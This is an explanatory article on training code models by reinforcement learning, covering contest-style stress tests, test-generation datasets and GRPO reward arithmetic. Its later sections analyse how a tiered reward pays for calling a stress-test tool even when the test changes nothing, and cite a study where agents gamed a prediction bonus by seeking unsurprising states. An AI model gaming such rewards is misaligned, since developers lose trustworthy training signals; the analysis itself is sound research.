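# Reward shaping that trains code models to test their own programs

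## Stress tests, input generators and how code models are trained by reinforcement learning

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Developers often improve one by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a programming problem several times, a computer runs each finished program on tests that the model never sees, and a training step then makes the attempts that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. Usually the reward depends only on the final program. Some developers also reward the way the model worked, especially testing its own program before submitting it. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the model could use a tool named python-stress to time its program on large inputs, and attempts that used the tool received a higher reward.

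The hidden tests and the tool both come from programming contests, where people worked out how to catch faulty programs long before language models wrote code.

### A contest problem and its verdicts

A contest problem begins with a statement describing the task, the format of the input and output, and the constraints ("the list has at most 200,000 numbers"). It also includes one or two public examples, each an input with its correct output, and limits on running time and memory. The organisers keep a larger set of tests hidden. Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, a specification for preparing contest problems, has a "sample" folder for the public examples and a "secret" folder for the hidden tests.

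A program that prints the wrong output gets the verdict "wrong answer". One that is still running when its time is up gets "time limit exceeded", and one that crashes, say by reading past the end of a list, gets "run-time error". A submission that fails even one test is rejected. According to NWERC's *kattis team guide*, the judging system starts the program afresh for each test file and stops at the first error.

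A program may therefore have faults other than the one its verdict reports. According to the ICPC, the main university programming contest, a program that is both slow and wrong can receive either a time-limit or a wrong-answer verdict. A time-limit verdict also doesn't show that the program's output up to then was right. Zheng and colleagues give the same caution about the four labels they use for finished attempts: correct, resource-limit failure (over the time or memory limit), correctness failure (a wrong answer or a crash) and format error (no readable program).

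### The testing kit

People who set programming contest problems write small helper programs to produce and check their tests. One of these, the input generator, prints valid test inputs. *What are generators?*, a tutorial on the contest site Codeforces, explains that generators are needed because nobody can type out an array of 200,000 numbers by hand. Language models have the same problem. The prompt in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) lets a model write an input directly or write a generator, and recommends the generator for large cases because typing 100,000 elements as text is not feasible.

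A validator checks that a test input obeys the problem's constraints. Without one, an invalid test can cause correct programs to be rejected. For example, suppose the task is to order jobs so that each comes after its prerequisites. If a test contains two jobs that each require the other, no correct answer exists. Codeforces requires a validator for every problem and notes that even the setters of the 2007 world finals made this kind of mistake.

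A brute-force solution tries every possibility. It is far too slow to win a contest, but it is short and hard to get wrong, so it can give reliable answers for small inputs. *CP-Agent* (2026), a system that solves contest problems automatically, prompts a model to write such a program and instructs it not to optimise.

The last piece is the output checker, which decides whether a program's output is right. Often it only compares text. But *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several acceptable outputs. For those problems, the checker has to examine the answer itself, for instance by confirming that every job in the list comes after its prerequisites.

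### A wrong program and the input that exposes it

In one example problem, a program receives a few coin denominations, always including 1, and an amount. It must print the smallest number of coins that makes up the amount, using each denomination as many times as needed. The public example has coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 and the amount 63; the answer is 6 (25 + 25 + 10 + 1 + 1 + 1).

A natural first idea is greedy: take the largest coin that fits, and repeat.

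```python
def greedy(coins, amount):
    count = 0
    for c in sorted(coins, reverse=True):
        count += amount // c
        amount %= c
    return count
```

This prints 6 on the public example, and it works for most currencies that people actually carry. To find out whether it always works, the programmer writes a generator. Ten lines are enough:

```python
import random, sys
random.seed(int(sys.argv[1]))
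largest, top = int(sys.argv[2]), int(sys.argv[3])
k = random.randint(1, 4)
coins = {1}
while len(coins) < k:
    coins.add(random.randint(2, largest))
amount = random.randint(1, top)
print(k, amount)
print(*sorted(coins))
```

The first argument is a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so that the same seed always gives the same input. The other two cap the coin values and the amount. The brute-force solution tries every coin as the next one and keeps the best result:

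```python
def fewest(coins, amount):
    if amount == 0:
        return 0
    return 1 + min(fewest(coins, amount - c)
                   for c in coins if c <= amount)
```

A loop runs the generator with seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on, with coins up to 6 and amounts up to 12, gives each input to both programs and stops when their answers differ. It stops, for example, on coins 1, 3 and 4 with the amount 6, where the greedy program uses three coins (4 + 1 + 1) but the brute-force solution uses only two (3 + 3). Such an input is called a counterexample, which is a valid input on which a program gives a wrong answer, crashes or exceeds its limits.

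With these settings, the greedy program gives a wrong answer on one random input in 30, so a hundred inputs have about a 97 per cent chance of exposing the error. The inputs have to stay small because the brute-force solution slows down sharply as they grow. With coins of 1 and 2 alone, it makes more than six trillion calls for an amount of 60.

Gonzalez Rosales, a competitive programmer, demonstrates the same procedure on a search program that should return the first position of a number in a sorted list but returns whichever matching position it finds. His generator makes lists of at most ten numbers. The two programs disagreed on the eleventh test in one run and on the seventh in another.

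When the two programs disagree, either could be wrong, though the simpler one is usually more trustworthy. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when the same author wrote both programs, as when a code model writes its own brute-force solution, because a misreading of the problem statement will tend to appear in both.

### A right program that is too slow

Another task is to count the inversions in a list, meaning the pairs in which an earlier number is larger than a later one. The obvious program compares every pair.

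```python
count = 0
for i in range(n):
    for j in range(i + 1, n):
        if a[i] > a[j]:
            count += 1
```

The quadratic program for counting inversions in a list is practically the brute-force solution and is correct on every input, so comparing the two will never reveal an error. But its work grows with the square of the list's length. *UniCode* (2025), a paper on building tests for code models, calculates the running time for lists of up to 20 million numbers, with a limit of 5 seconds and a machine that performs 100 million operations a second. A method that counts inversions while sorting the list needs about 484 million operations and just fits. The quadratic program needs about 400 trillion, which would take 46 days. Yet it finishes within two seconds on 10,000 numbers, so it will pass a test set whose lists are no longer than that.

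The tester can show that the program is too slow by timing it on 20 million numbers printed by a generator, without knowing the correct output.

### Two procedures with one name

Contest programmers and researchers use the term "stress test" for two procedures. A comparison stress test runs a solution and a slow but simple solution on many generated inputs and checks whether their outputs differ. A timing stress test runs one solution on large generated inputs to check whether it finishes in time.

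| | Comparison stress test | Timing stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | many and small | few, near the largest size allowed |
| Also needed | a brute-force solution | a clock |
| Finds | wrong answers, and crashes on small inputs | slowness, and crashes on large inputs |
| Misses | slowness on large inputs | wrong answers, since nothing checks the output |

Papers on code models use "stress test" to mean either comparing programs with brute-force solutions or timing them on demanding inputs, often without saying which. *NO STRESS NO GAIN*, by Singh, Bhowmick and colleagues, uses the term for comparison. It generates several brute-force solutions and uses them to filter a model's candidate programs. This filter solved up to 246 of 307 olympiad problems, 17 more than taking the model's most common answer. *TRACE* (2026), which measures the efficiency of programs that models translate from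 one language to another, uses the term for timing. It generates inputs in rounds and keeps the ones that take the most time or memory. *CodeHacker* (2026) uses the term for inputs of maximum size or awkward structure, which expose faults including crashes, numerical overflow and slowness.

The model gives the python-stress tool of Zheng and colleagues a solution and an input generator, and the tool reports how long the run took. A reward for using the tool therefore encourages the model to check how fast its program is. The greedy coin program would do well on such a check because it runs quickly, even though it gives wrong answers on some inputs.

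### CodeContests+ and the quality of hidden tests

Hidden tests have to do both jobs, and during training they also determine which attempts earn the reward, so if the tests are weak, the model learns from false verdicts. Good tests are scarce because contest sites publish statements and submitted solutions but keep most of their tests private. An earlier dataset, CodeContests, generated tests by altering existing inputs, a method called mutation, but the results often broke the problem's own rules. When Wang and colleagues ran validators over its 1.18 million generated tests, only 67.1 per cent obeyed the constraints.

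Their replacement, CodeContests+, uses two language-model agents to create test inputs for each problem. The generator agent reads the statement, lists the constraints and thinks of mistakes contestants might make. It then writes a generator program with adjustable settings and about 20 commands that run it at different sizes and on special cases. The validator agent independently writes a program that checks every generated input against the constraints. When an input fails, the generator agent receives a report of the broken constraint and revises its program, and this repeats until all inputs pass. A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs, and a third agent picks a standard checker or writes a special one.

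The agents write their generators with testlib. MikeMirzayanov notes in his introduction to the library that problem setters use it for Codeforces rounds and many other contests. Wang and colleagues derive the random seed from the text of the command, so the same command produces the same test on any machine, and adding a meaningless label to the command produces a different test.

Validators can be wrong too. The system runs each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which catches validators that reject good inputs. It has no automatic way to catch validators that overlook a constraint, so a small number of invalid tests get through, which Wang and colleagues accept.

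CodeContests+ has 11,690 problems, with an average of 25 tests each in its smallest version and 98 in its largest. To evaluate the tests, the team ran them on 1.72 million real submissions whose verdicts were already known. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems compared, the old tests rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions, which made those problems practically impossible to solve and useless for training. The largest version of CodeContests+ has almost twice as many problems with reliable tests as the old dataset, and the smallest has over 80 per cent more, with a quarter of the tests.

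The effect on a trained model was smaller. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on each dataset and compared the results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. The share of problems solved rose from 95.8 to 96.5 per cent on easy problems, from 78.6 to 81.2 on medium ones and from 32.9 to 34.0 on hard ones.

The difference is larger in how programs fail. Zheng and colleagues, who train on the smallest version of CodeContests+, found that a model trained on the old dataset exceeded time or memory limits in 28.9 per cent of its attempts at hard LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 15.8 per cent after training on CodeContests+. The old dataset has more tests per problem, but its inputs are rarely large enough to make a slow program time out, so training rarely penalises quadratic loops.

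Later work keeps the general design but changes individual steps. *AutoCode* (2025) generates exhaustive small inputs, random and extreme inputs, and worst-case structures meant to cause timeouts, then discards any that fail validation. In *CodeContests-O* (2026), a model can also repair the generator program when the program cannot produce hard enough cases. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) uses the outputs that several human solutions agree on as the expected outputs.

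### From test results to an update

A trajectory is one complete attempt at a problem, including all the reasoning, any tool calls and the final program. In each training cycle, the model produces a group of trajectories for the same problem. The runs of Zheng and colleagues and those of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a well-known reasoning model, both used groups of 16. The training system runs each final program on the hidden tests and converts the result into a numerical reward. It then uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights and repeats the cycle with other problems.

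An outcome reward depends only on whether the final program passes the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues give +1 to a program that passes them all and −1 to any other, so a program that fails one test out of 25 gets the same reward as one that does not compile. The number of tests the model itself ran while writing the program does not affect the reward.

The next step is to decide how strongly to reinforce each trajectory. Older methods train a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which takes the average of the group as its standard. The group-relative advantage of trajectory *i*, in a group of *G* trajectories with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, is

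$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. If 4 of 16 trajectories pass, with rewards of +1 and −1, the mean is −0.5, the standard deviation is 0.87, and the advantage is +1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure.

Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because the division cancels the scale. The division also magnifies rare results. If only one trajectory in 16 passes, its advantage is +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this gives more weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Software packages compute the standard deviation in different ways, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. The other common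 convention turns +1.73 into +1.68. Zheng and colleagues use a variant, Dr.GRPO, that leaves the division out.

With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a trajectory the same advantage. A positive advantage makes all of those tokens more likely in future and a negative one makes them all less likely, within a cap on how far a single update can go. GRPO cannot distinguish the steps that led to the result from those that didn't. A careful stress test in a failed trajectory therefore becomes less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure, and a pointless tool call in a successful trajectory becomes more likely. Testing can become more common only over many trajectories, and only if trajectories with tests pass more often than those without.

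Reward shaping means adding or changing reward so that it also depends on how the model worked. People usually do this because pass-or-fail results carry little information, especially on hard problems, where passes are rare. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes several remedies. One system gives extra reward to programs whose structure resembles a reference solution, and others score intermediate steps. The survey recommends keeping test results as the main reward and using such additions only where they are consistent with those results.

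Reward shaping matters most when the outcome reward provides no training signal. If all 16 programs in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Giving a slightly higher reward to the failed trajectories that ran a test makes the advantages nonzero, so the update reinforces testing even though no attempt solved the problem.

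## Whether a pass-or-fail reward is enough to make a model test its code

A model trained only on a pass-or-fail reward may test its code enough, contrary to what developers assume when they add a bonus for testing. If testing helps the model submit correct programs, the pass-or-fail reward should make it more common, and there is no reason to reward testing that doesn't help. A pass-or-fail reward also lets the model learn which checks suit which problems, whereas a developer who adds a bonus has to choose them in advance.

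### o3's brute-force checks

The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares systems that OpenAI entered or tried out in programming contests. People designed the testing procedure for one of them, o1-ioi. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each separately scored part of a problem, as well as input generators and validators. The system kept 256 random inputs that at least three quarters of the validators accepted. It then grouped the programs whose outputs matched on all of those inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. Submitting 50 programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average.

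A later model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no such procedure. OpenAI observed that when an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a simple brute-force solution and compared its outputs with those of its faster program, a strategy nobody had given it. On the same olympiad problems, again with 50 submissions, o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi had needed 10,000 submissions per problem to pass that threshold. On Codeforces, o3 was rated 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi.

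OpenAI's published example is a small stress test that compares the two programs. It generates ten random strings of one to four letters, using only a and b, and compares the programs' answers to up to three questions about each string. A program that failed on one in 30 such strings would pass this test about seven times in ten.

A model can start stress testing its code without being rewarded for it, but o3 probably didn't invent the method. OpenAI had already trained its predecessor, o1, to write and run code, and contest programmers have long explained brute-force comparison in public tutorials, which are likely to be in a language model's training text. OpenAI doesn't report how often o3 checked its code or give a score for o3 without the checks. Some of the 183-point gain over o1-ioi must come from the much larger amount of training.

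### Self-checking in R1-Code-Interpreter

In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) published more detail about their reward and training data. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 107 kinds of reasoning and planning task and tested them on 37 others. For each question, the model could write a Python program, run it and read the output up to eight times.

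The models first learned to imitate 6,500 worked examples that GPT-4o had written, all of which ended in a correct answer. They were then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, making five attempts at each question. A correct answer earned 1 point, the right format added 0.1, and a wrong format subtracted 0.1. Taking more than six turns also lowered the reward by 0.1. Checking an answer earned nothing, and could lead to that 0.1 penalty if it took the model past the sixth turn.

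Even so, the share of attempts in which the model wrote code to check an earlier answer rose substantially during reinforcement learning. In one example, the model had to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its first search program ran out of time, so the model wrote a faster one, which found a list of moves. The model then wrote another program that carried out the moves and confirmed that they led to the required stacks.

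| Correct answers on the 37 test tasks | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, text only | 18.3% | 32.2% | 44.1% |
| Untrained, with Python | 20.1% | 38.1% | 44.4% |
| After the worked examples | 48.0% | 57.0% | 60.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 58.0% | 66.6% | 72.4% |

The worked examples contributed more to the improvement than reinforcement learning did, and reinforcement learning without them achieved little. Ordinary GRPO raised the largest model's score only from 60.1 to 63.6 per cent. The rest of its gain came when the team started with questions the model answered correctly about half the time and added the others in stages.

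A list of moves is also easier to check than a contest program. The list answers a single question, so the model can check it by carrying out the moves, whereas a contest program has to be right on every valid input. Errors were similarly easier to find in *ReTool* (2025), in which a model began to repair its own faulty code during reinforcement learning, although its training data contained no examples of such repairs. The faulty code had crashed with an error message, so the model did not have to look for the fault.

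### Why a model may never find out that testing pays

Testing uses up a limited budget of tokens and turns, because the model has to write the test, run it and read the result. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, measured how much testing uses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write new test files, it read 49 per cent fewer tokens per issue and solved 304 issues instead of 317. Given the same instruction, DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner read 33 per cent fewer tokens and solved 291 instead of 300. Neither loss is statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of about six percentage points for either model.

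A model that rarely tests also has few chances to learn that testing helps. Suppose that testing is a single yes-or-no choice, which the model makes in a share *q* of its attempts. Let Δ be the average reward of tested attempts minus that of untested ones. The average reward over all attempts then rises by Δ for each unit of *q*, and *q* itself changes at a rate of *q*(1 − *q*) as the model's log-odds of testing change. The push that training gives to those log-odds is therefore proportional to

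$$q(1-q)\,\Delta$$

The factor in front of Δ falls from 0.25 when the model tests in half of its attempts to about 0.02 when it tests in 2 per cent of them, which makes the push nearly 13 times weaker.

The pass-or-fail signal is also noisier when the model rarely tests its code. Suppose tested attempts pass 50 per cent of the time and untested ones 40 per cent. If the model tests its code in half of all attempts, the gap reaches twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) after about 400 attempts. If it tests in only 2 per cent, this takes about 5,100 attempts, or some 320 groups of 16.

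Untested programs that pass by luck also reduce Δ, because they get the same reward as tested programs that pass. On problems where 95 per cent of untested programs pass, testing can raise the pass rate by at most five percentage points. With rewards of +1 and −1, Δ is then at most 0.1, before subtracting any length penalty.

Outcome rewards have increased tool use in some studies and reduced it in others. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a rise from 2.2 to 6.8 tool-call turns in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, more than the paper estimates a correct answer needs. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), the average on an arithmetic puzzle rose from less than one working call per attempt to about one. But tool use fell to almost nothing in *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), where models answered questions about space and depth in images. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and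 colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for correctly judging whether programs were right, and its calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one.

In the image tasks, accuracy improved even as the model used tools less. Models without any access to tools did worse, so the model had apparently learned something from its early tool calls that it could later apply without making them. Rewarding the calls brought only marginal gains and made the attempts more alike. The decline in tool use is therefore not a clear argument for rewarding it.

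### Asking for tests and paying only for the result

Rewarding the model for tests raises Δ. A developer can instead leave the reward alone and raise *q* by asking for tests in the prompt. Meta did this when it trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model described in *CWM* (2025). In its "agentic coding" environment, the model works on contest problems in Python or C++ and can run commands and create or edit files. The prompt asks it to write and run tests and to use them to improve its solution. The reward depends only on the hidden tests, with +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure.

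This environment supplied a fifth of the tasks at the start of reinforcement learning and a quarter later. Contest problems without tools made up an equal share. The rest were mathematics and software repair tasks.

In one of Meta's examples of this testing, the task is to decide whether every two equal letters in a string have an even number of characters between them. The model writes a C++ program, works out by hand what it should print for strings such as "abba" and "aabba", then compiles and runs the program and compares the outputs with its predictions. This is a real test, but it covers a few short strings and is neither a comparison stress test nor a timing stress test. The model concludes that the program is fast enough by reasoning that the work grows in proportion to the string's length.

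Because Meta trained on all these tasks together, we cannot tell from the model's final scores how much the request for tests contributed. Meta also did not use a pure outcome reward for every task. For coding and mathematics, it initially reduced the reward for correct answers longer than 8,000 tokens, then gradually raised this threshold to 64,000. An unnecessary test can therefore lower the reward by making the answer too long. In software repair, where the prompt also asks for thorough tests, a failed repair got 0 instead of −1 if it was similar enough to the project developers' fix. Meta found this useful for difficult issues on which no attempt passed. However, a model can earn this higher reward by matching the known fix closely enough, without running any tests.

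### What agents do when someone tells them to test

A prompt can make models test more often. When Zhi Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.2 choose whether to write test files, it did so for only 2.4 per cent of the SWE-bench issues. When they asked for at least one new test file, it wrote them for another 93 per cent. It produced 20 per cent more output but still solved 359 issues, with 27 newly solved and 27 newly failed.

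How well the models test is a separate question. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, the programmer Dan Luu (2026) compared 26 versions of a prompt that told OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, to implement the data compression format Zstd in Rust. According to Luu's earlier post on the same task, the agent worked from the format's published specification, without internet access and without seeing the tests. One version of the prompt said nothing about testing, and most of the others named a technique or a tool. Four further conditions gave the agent a "skill", a file of instructions it could open. Luu ran each condition 80 times at medium reasoning effort and 80 times at a very high setting, and counted the programs that passed every hidden test.

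No condition did much better than the others, and the prompt without testing instructions did well above average. Judging by their logs, this is because most agents wrote the ordinary unit tests they would have written anyway and used the named technique superficially.

| Instruction | What the agents did in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Differential testing (compare several implementations) | 135 compared something; none wrote two full implementations |
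| Fuzzing (try random inputs) | 10 generated random inputs with a valid structure; 5 of these found real bugs |
| QuickCheck (a library that checks general properties on random inputs) | 63 checked only one property |
| Test-driven development (write the test before the code) | 67 had a failing test before writing much code, against none with the plain prompt |
| Kani (a tool that checks Rust code exhaustively within set limits) | 1 caught a non-trivial bug and corrected the code |
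| Audit the finished code | 152 did so; 151 reported a problem and changed something |

Differential testing is the closest of these to o3's brute-force check, and it had the third-worst result. When the agents wrote two versions of something to compare, they tended to write the same thing both times and repeat the bug. A contest problem usually has a slow solution that shares little with the fast one, but even a slow decoder for a compression format depends on the same reading of the specification as a fast one.

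Other tests were ineffective because of their inputs. Purely random bytes are almost never valid Zstd data, so most of the fuzzing exercised only the code that rejects bad input. Zstd also stores some sequences of bits in reverse, which agents often recognised as a likely source of mistakes. One agent that Luu describes wrote a test for this using a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions, so the test passed even though the program was wrong.

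A short skill that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes scored highest. In it, Luu told the agent to list likely mistakes before starting, to prefer lopsided inputs and inputs on either side of a boundary, and to steer random inputs towards interesting cases. Luu also advised deriving risky parts again from scratch, but the agents almost never did, so it is hard to say which part of the skill helped, if any.

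Luu warns against reading much into the ranking. Agents given the prompt "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than those given the plain prompt but behaved no differently, so gaps of that size are probably due to chance. The main comparison covers one task, one model and one agent program. A smaller experiment on IMAP, an email protocol, gave similar results with 40 runs per condition. Luu calls the post a quick write-up, and it leaves out most of the experimental details.

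Luu's experiment shows that a prompt can make a technique common without making it useful. Luu wonders why AI companies haven't built training environments that teach agents to test well, given how good agents have become at making programs faster, and takes the single Kani success as a hint that models could learn to test this way. But only five of 160 runs used fuzzing usefully, a *q* of about 3 per cent, even though the prompt asked for fuzzing, so an outcome reward would have few good examples to reinforce.

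### When an outcome reward seems to suffice

In all the successful cases, the model could already do some of what the reward later strengthened. OpenAI had trained o1 to run code before it trained o3. The models in R1-Code-Interpreter had been trained on thousands of worked examples, and the one in *Learning to Use Tools* had also had supervised training with tools. If a model never tests its code, or its tests never catch anything, an outcome reward has no useful testing to reinforce.

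The problems also have to be of the right difficulty. If a share *p* of the attempts at a question succeed and each group has *G* attempts, the average squared distance between a reward of 0 or 1 and the group's mean is

$$p(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

Yongchao Chen and colleagues show that this quantity limits the strength of the training signal when GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. It is largest when half of the attempts succeed and zero when all or none do. For groups of five, it is 0.2 at a success rate of one half but only 0.04 at one in twenty. In the later part of its training on contest and repair tasks, Meta likewise used only those that the model solved between 10 and 70 per cent of the time. For repair tasks that the model never solved, Meta at first included the hidden test in the prompt as a hint and later removed it. The hint raised the success rate from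 zero to about 30 per cent. Developers can therefore get a signal from very hard problems without rewarding the model for testing.

Finally, testing has to change the pass-or-fail result often enough to be worth the effort. This can happen on contest problems with a simple brute-force solution, where a small test exposes mistakes that the model can fix, if the hidden tests would also have caught them. The original CodeContests data has mostly small inputs, so a model gains almost nothing by timing its program, however often it does so.

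## What the reward table pays for, in numbers

For one stage of their tool training, Zheng and colleagues used a tiered reward, a table that sets the reward by both the result and the kind of tool. They wanted the model to use python-stress, which times a program on large inputs.

| | Used python-stress | Used only other tools | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program passes | +1 | +0.5 | *a* |
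| Program fails | −0.2 | not stated | −1 |

The paper gives no value, *a*, for a pass without any tool. In the previous stage, which encouraged a different tool, the least favoured way of passing earned 0, and it would be odd to reward an untested pass more than the +0.5 for a pass with other tools. So *a* is probably between 0 and 0.5. Most of the examples below still use *a* = 1, because that value most favours skipping the test.

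### Expected reward with and without a stress test

Let *q* now stand for the pass rate of attempts that include a stress test, and *p* for the pass rate of attempts without any tool. The expected rewards are

$$E_{\text{test}} = q \cdot 1 + (1-q)(-0.2) = 1.2q - 0.2$$

$$E_{\text{no tool}} = p \cdot a + (1-p)(-1) = (a+1)p - 1$$

A model that always runs a stress test and always submits a wrong program earns −0.2 per attempt. With *a* = 1, a model that never tests has to pass 40 per cent of the time to earn as much. The required pass rate rises to 53 per cent with *a* = 0.5 and 80 per cent with *a* = 0.

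Setting the two expressions equal gives the pass rate at which testing breaks even:

$$q = \frac{(a+1)p - 0.8}{1.2}$$

| Pass rate without a tool | Break-even with *a* = 1 | With *a* = 0.5 | With *a* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| 90% | 83% | 46% | 8% |
| 100% | 100% | 58% | 17% |

Where the formula gives a negative number, the table shows 0%. On a problem that the model solves half the time without tools, it could lose two thirds of its passes by testing and still receive the same reward. Testing can reduce passes because the model gets at most six tool calls per attempt, and a call used for timing can't be used to find a wrong answer.

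With *a* = 1, the incentive to add a stress test is strongest on hard problems and disappears on problems that the model always solves. If *a* is lower, even a model that never fails would get more reward by adding a stress test to every attempt.

### A stress test that changes nothing

Suppose the stress test has no effect on the final program, so that *q* = *p*. Testing then raises the expected reward by

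$$0.8 + (0.2 - a)p$$

With *a* = 1, the gain from a useless test is 0.8(1 − *p*), or 0.8 times the failure rate. A model that passes 30 per cent of the time gains 0.56, and one that passes 90 per cent of the time gains 0.08. With *a* = 0.5, the gains are 0.71 and 0.53.

The size of this gain matters because the push towards testing is proportional to Δ, the average reward of tested attempts minus that of untested ones. If tested attempts pass 50 per cent of the time and untested ones 40 per cent, as before, a pass-or-fail reward of +1 or −1 gives a Δ of 0.2. The table, with *a* = 1, raises Δ to 0.6, so the model should pick up testing about three times as fast. But Δ would be 0.48 even if the test did nothing and both pass rates were 40 per cent, so four fifths of the table's push towards testing does not depend on whether the test helps.

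The reward also doesn't depend on what the test contains, since a single python-stress call anywhere in the attempt is enough. According to Zheng and colleagues, python-stress works like the ordinary Python tool and has a different name so that they can track its use. A model that times its program and passes gets +0.5 if it ran the timing code with the ordinary tool, and +1 if it ran the same code with python-stress.

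After a stress test, a correct program still earns 1.2 more than a wrong one, so a model that can solve the problem gets more reward by doing so than by only testing. Without a tool, the difference is 1 + *a*. With *a* = 1, each extra percentage point of passes therefore adds 0.02 to the average reward without a test, but only 0.012 with one. Testing weakens the incentive to be correct, though the gap between passing and failing remains the largest difference in the table.

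### Eight failures in one group

Expected rewards show which behaviour earns more on average, but the training step only compares attempts within one group. For example, in a group of eight failed attempts at a hard problem, four might run a stress test and get −0.2, while the other four use no tool and get −1.

The mean reward is −0.6. Dr.GRPO only subtracts the mean, which gives an advantage of +0.4 to each attempt with a test and −0.4 to each without. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, here 0.4, which gives +1 and −1. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight advantages would be zero.

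Now let the bonus for testing be only 0.01, so that the rewards are −0.99 and −1.

| Bonus for a failed attempt with a test | Dr.GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.4 and −0.4 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.01 | +0.005 and −0.005 | +1 and −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making the bonus 80 times smaller makes the Dr.GRPO advantages 80 times smaller and leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the bonus, so the division cancels it. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant such as one millionth makes no practical difference here.)

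If a share *f* of the failed attempts ran a test and the bonus is *b*, the advantages are:

| | Attempt with a test | Attempt without |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | *b*(1 − *f*) | −*bf* |
| GRPO | √((1 − *f*)/*f*) | −√(*f*/(1 − *f*)) |

The bonus *b* does not appear in the GRPO row. When all 16 attempts at a problem fail and only one ran a test, that attempt's GRPO advantage is +3.87, the same as a lone correct program gets among 15 wrong ones. Setting the bonus at 0.01 therefore does not ensure that GRPO reinforces running a test less than solving a problem.

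The same cancellation appears in other settings. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) rewards answers for matching the majority and adds a small bonus to that reward. The paper points out that the bonus can never make a minority answer score higher than a majority one, but that it produces advantages of about normal size whenever all the answers agree. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two attempts per problem, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

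Zheng and colleagues use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update according to the size of recent ones, so the absolute size of an advantage matters little compared with its size relative to advantages from other problems. With Dr.GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward, a group with four passes among 16 attempts has advantages of +1.5 for each pass and −0.5 for each failure. An advantage of ±0.005 is negligible next to these, but ±0.4 is large enough to matter.

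### Three sizes of bonus and the same collapse

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Yu Wang, 2026) shows how much damage the division can do. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for completing the task and 0 for failing. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would see next and received a small reward if that prediction was more accurate than its previous one.

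With the bonus scaled by 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the agents ended up completing at most 1 per cent of the tasks. In the collapsed runs, the agents came to predict almost perfectly because they had settled into situations where nothing surprising happened. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as those without the bonus.

The experiment rewarded agents for predictions rather than for calling a tool. They could improve their predictions on every step, whereas a single stress test collects the whole testing bonus. The software also normalised over all the steps in a group together, which allowed much larger advantages than normalising over whole attempts. So the experiment doesn't imply that a testing bonus would ruin a code model. Changing the size of the prediction reward tenfold made no visible difference, which confirms the algebra. Removing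 the division made the reward harmless but not useful, since no version of it clearly beat training without it.

The cancellation holds only while the bonus is the main source of reward differences within the group. Wang's agents also lost reward for invalid actions, and if those penalties had varied more than the bonus did, they would have determined the advantages.

### Groups in which everything passes, or almost nothing does

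If all eight programs pass, a pass-or-fail reward again gives eight advantages of zero. Suppose instead that the reward table gives +1 to four attempts that used python-stress and +0.5 to four that used only other tools. The mean is 0.75, so the advantages are ±0.25 under Dr.GRPO and ±1 under GRPO. If the second four had used no tool and earned *a*, the Dr.GRPO advantages would be ±(1 − *a*)/2, which is zero for *a* = 1 and ±0.5 for *a* = 0.

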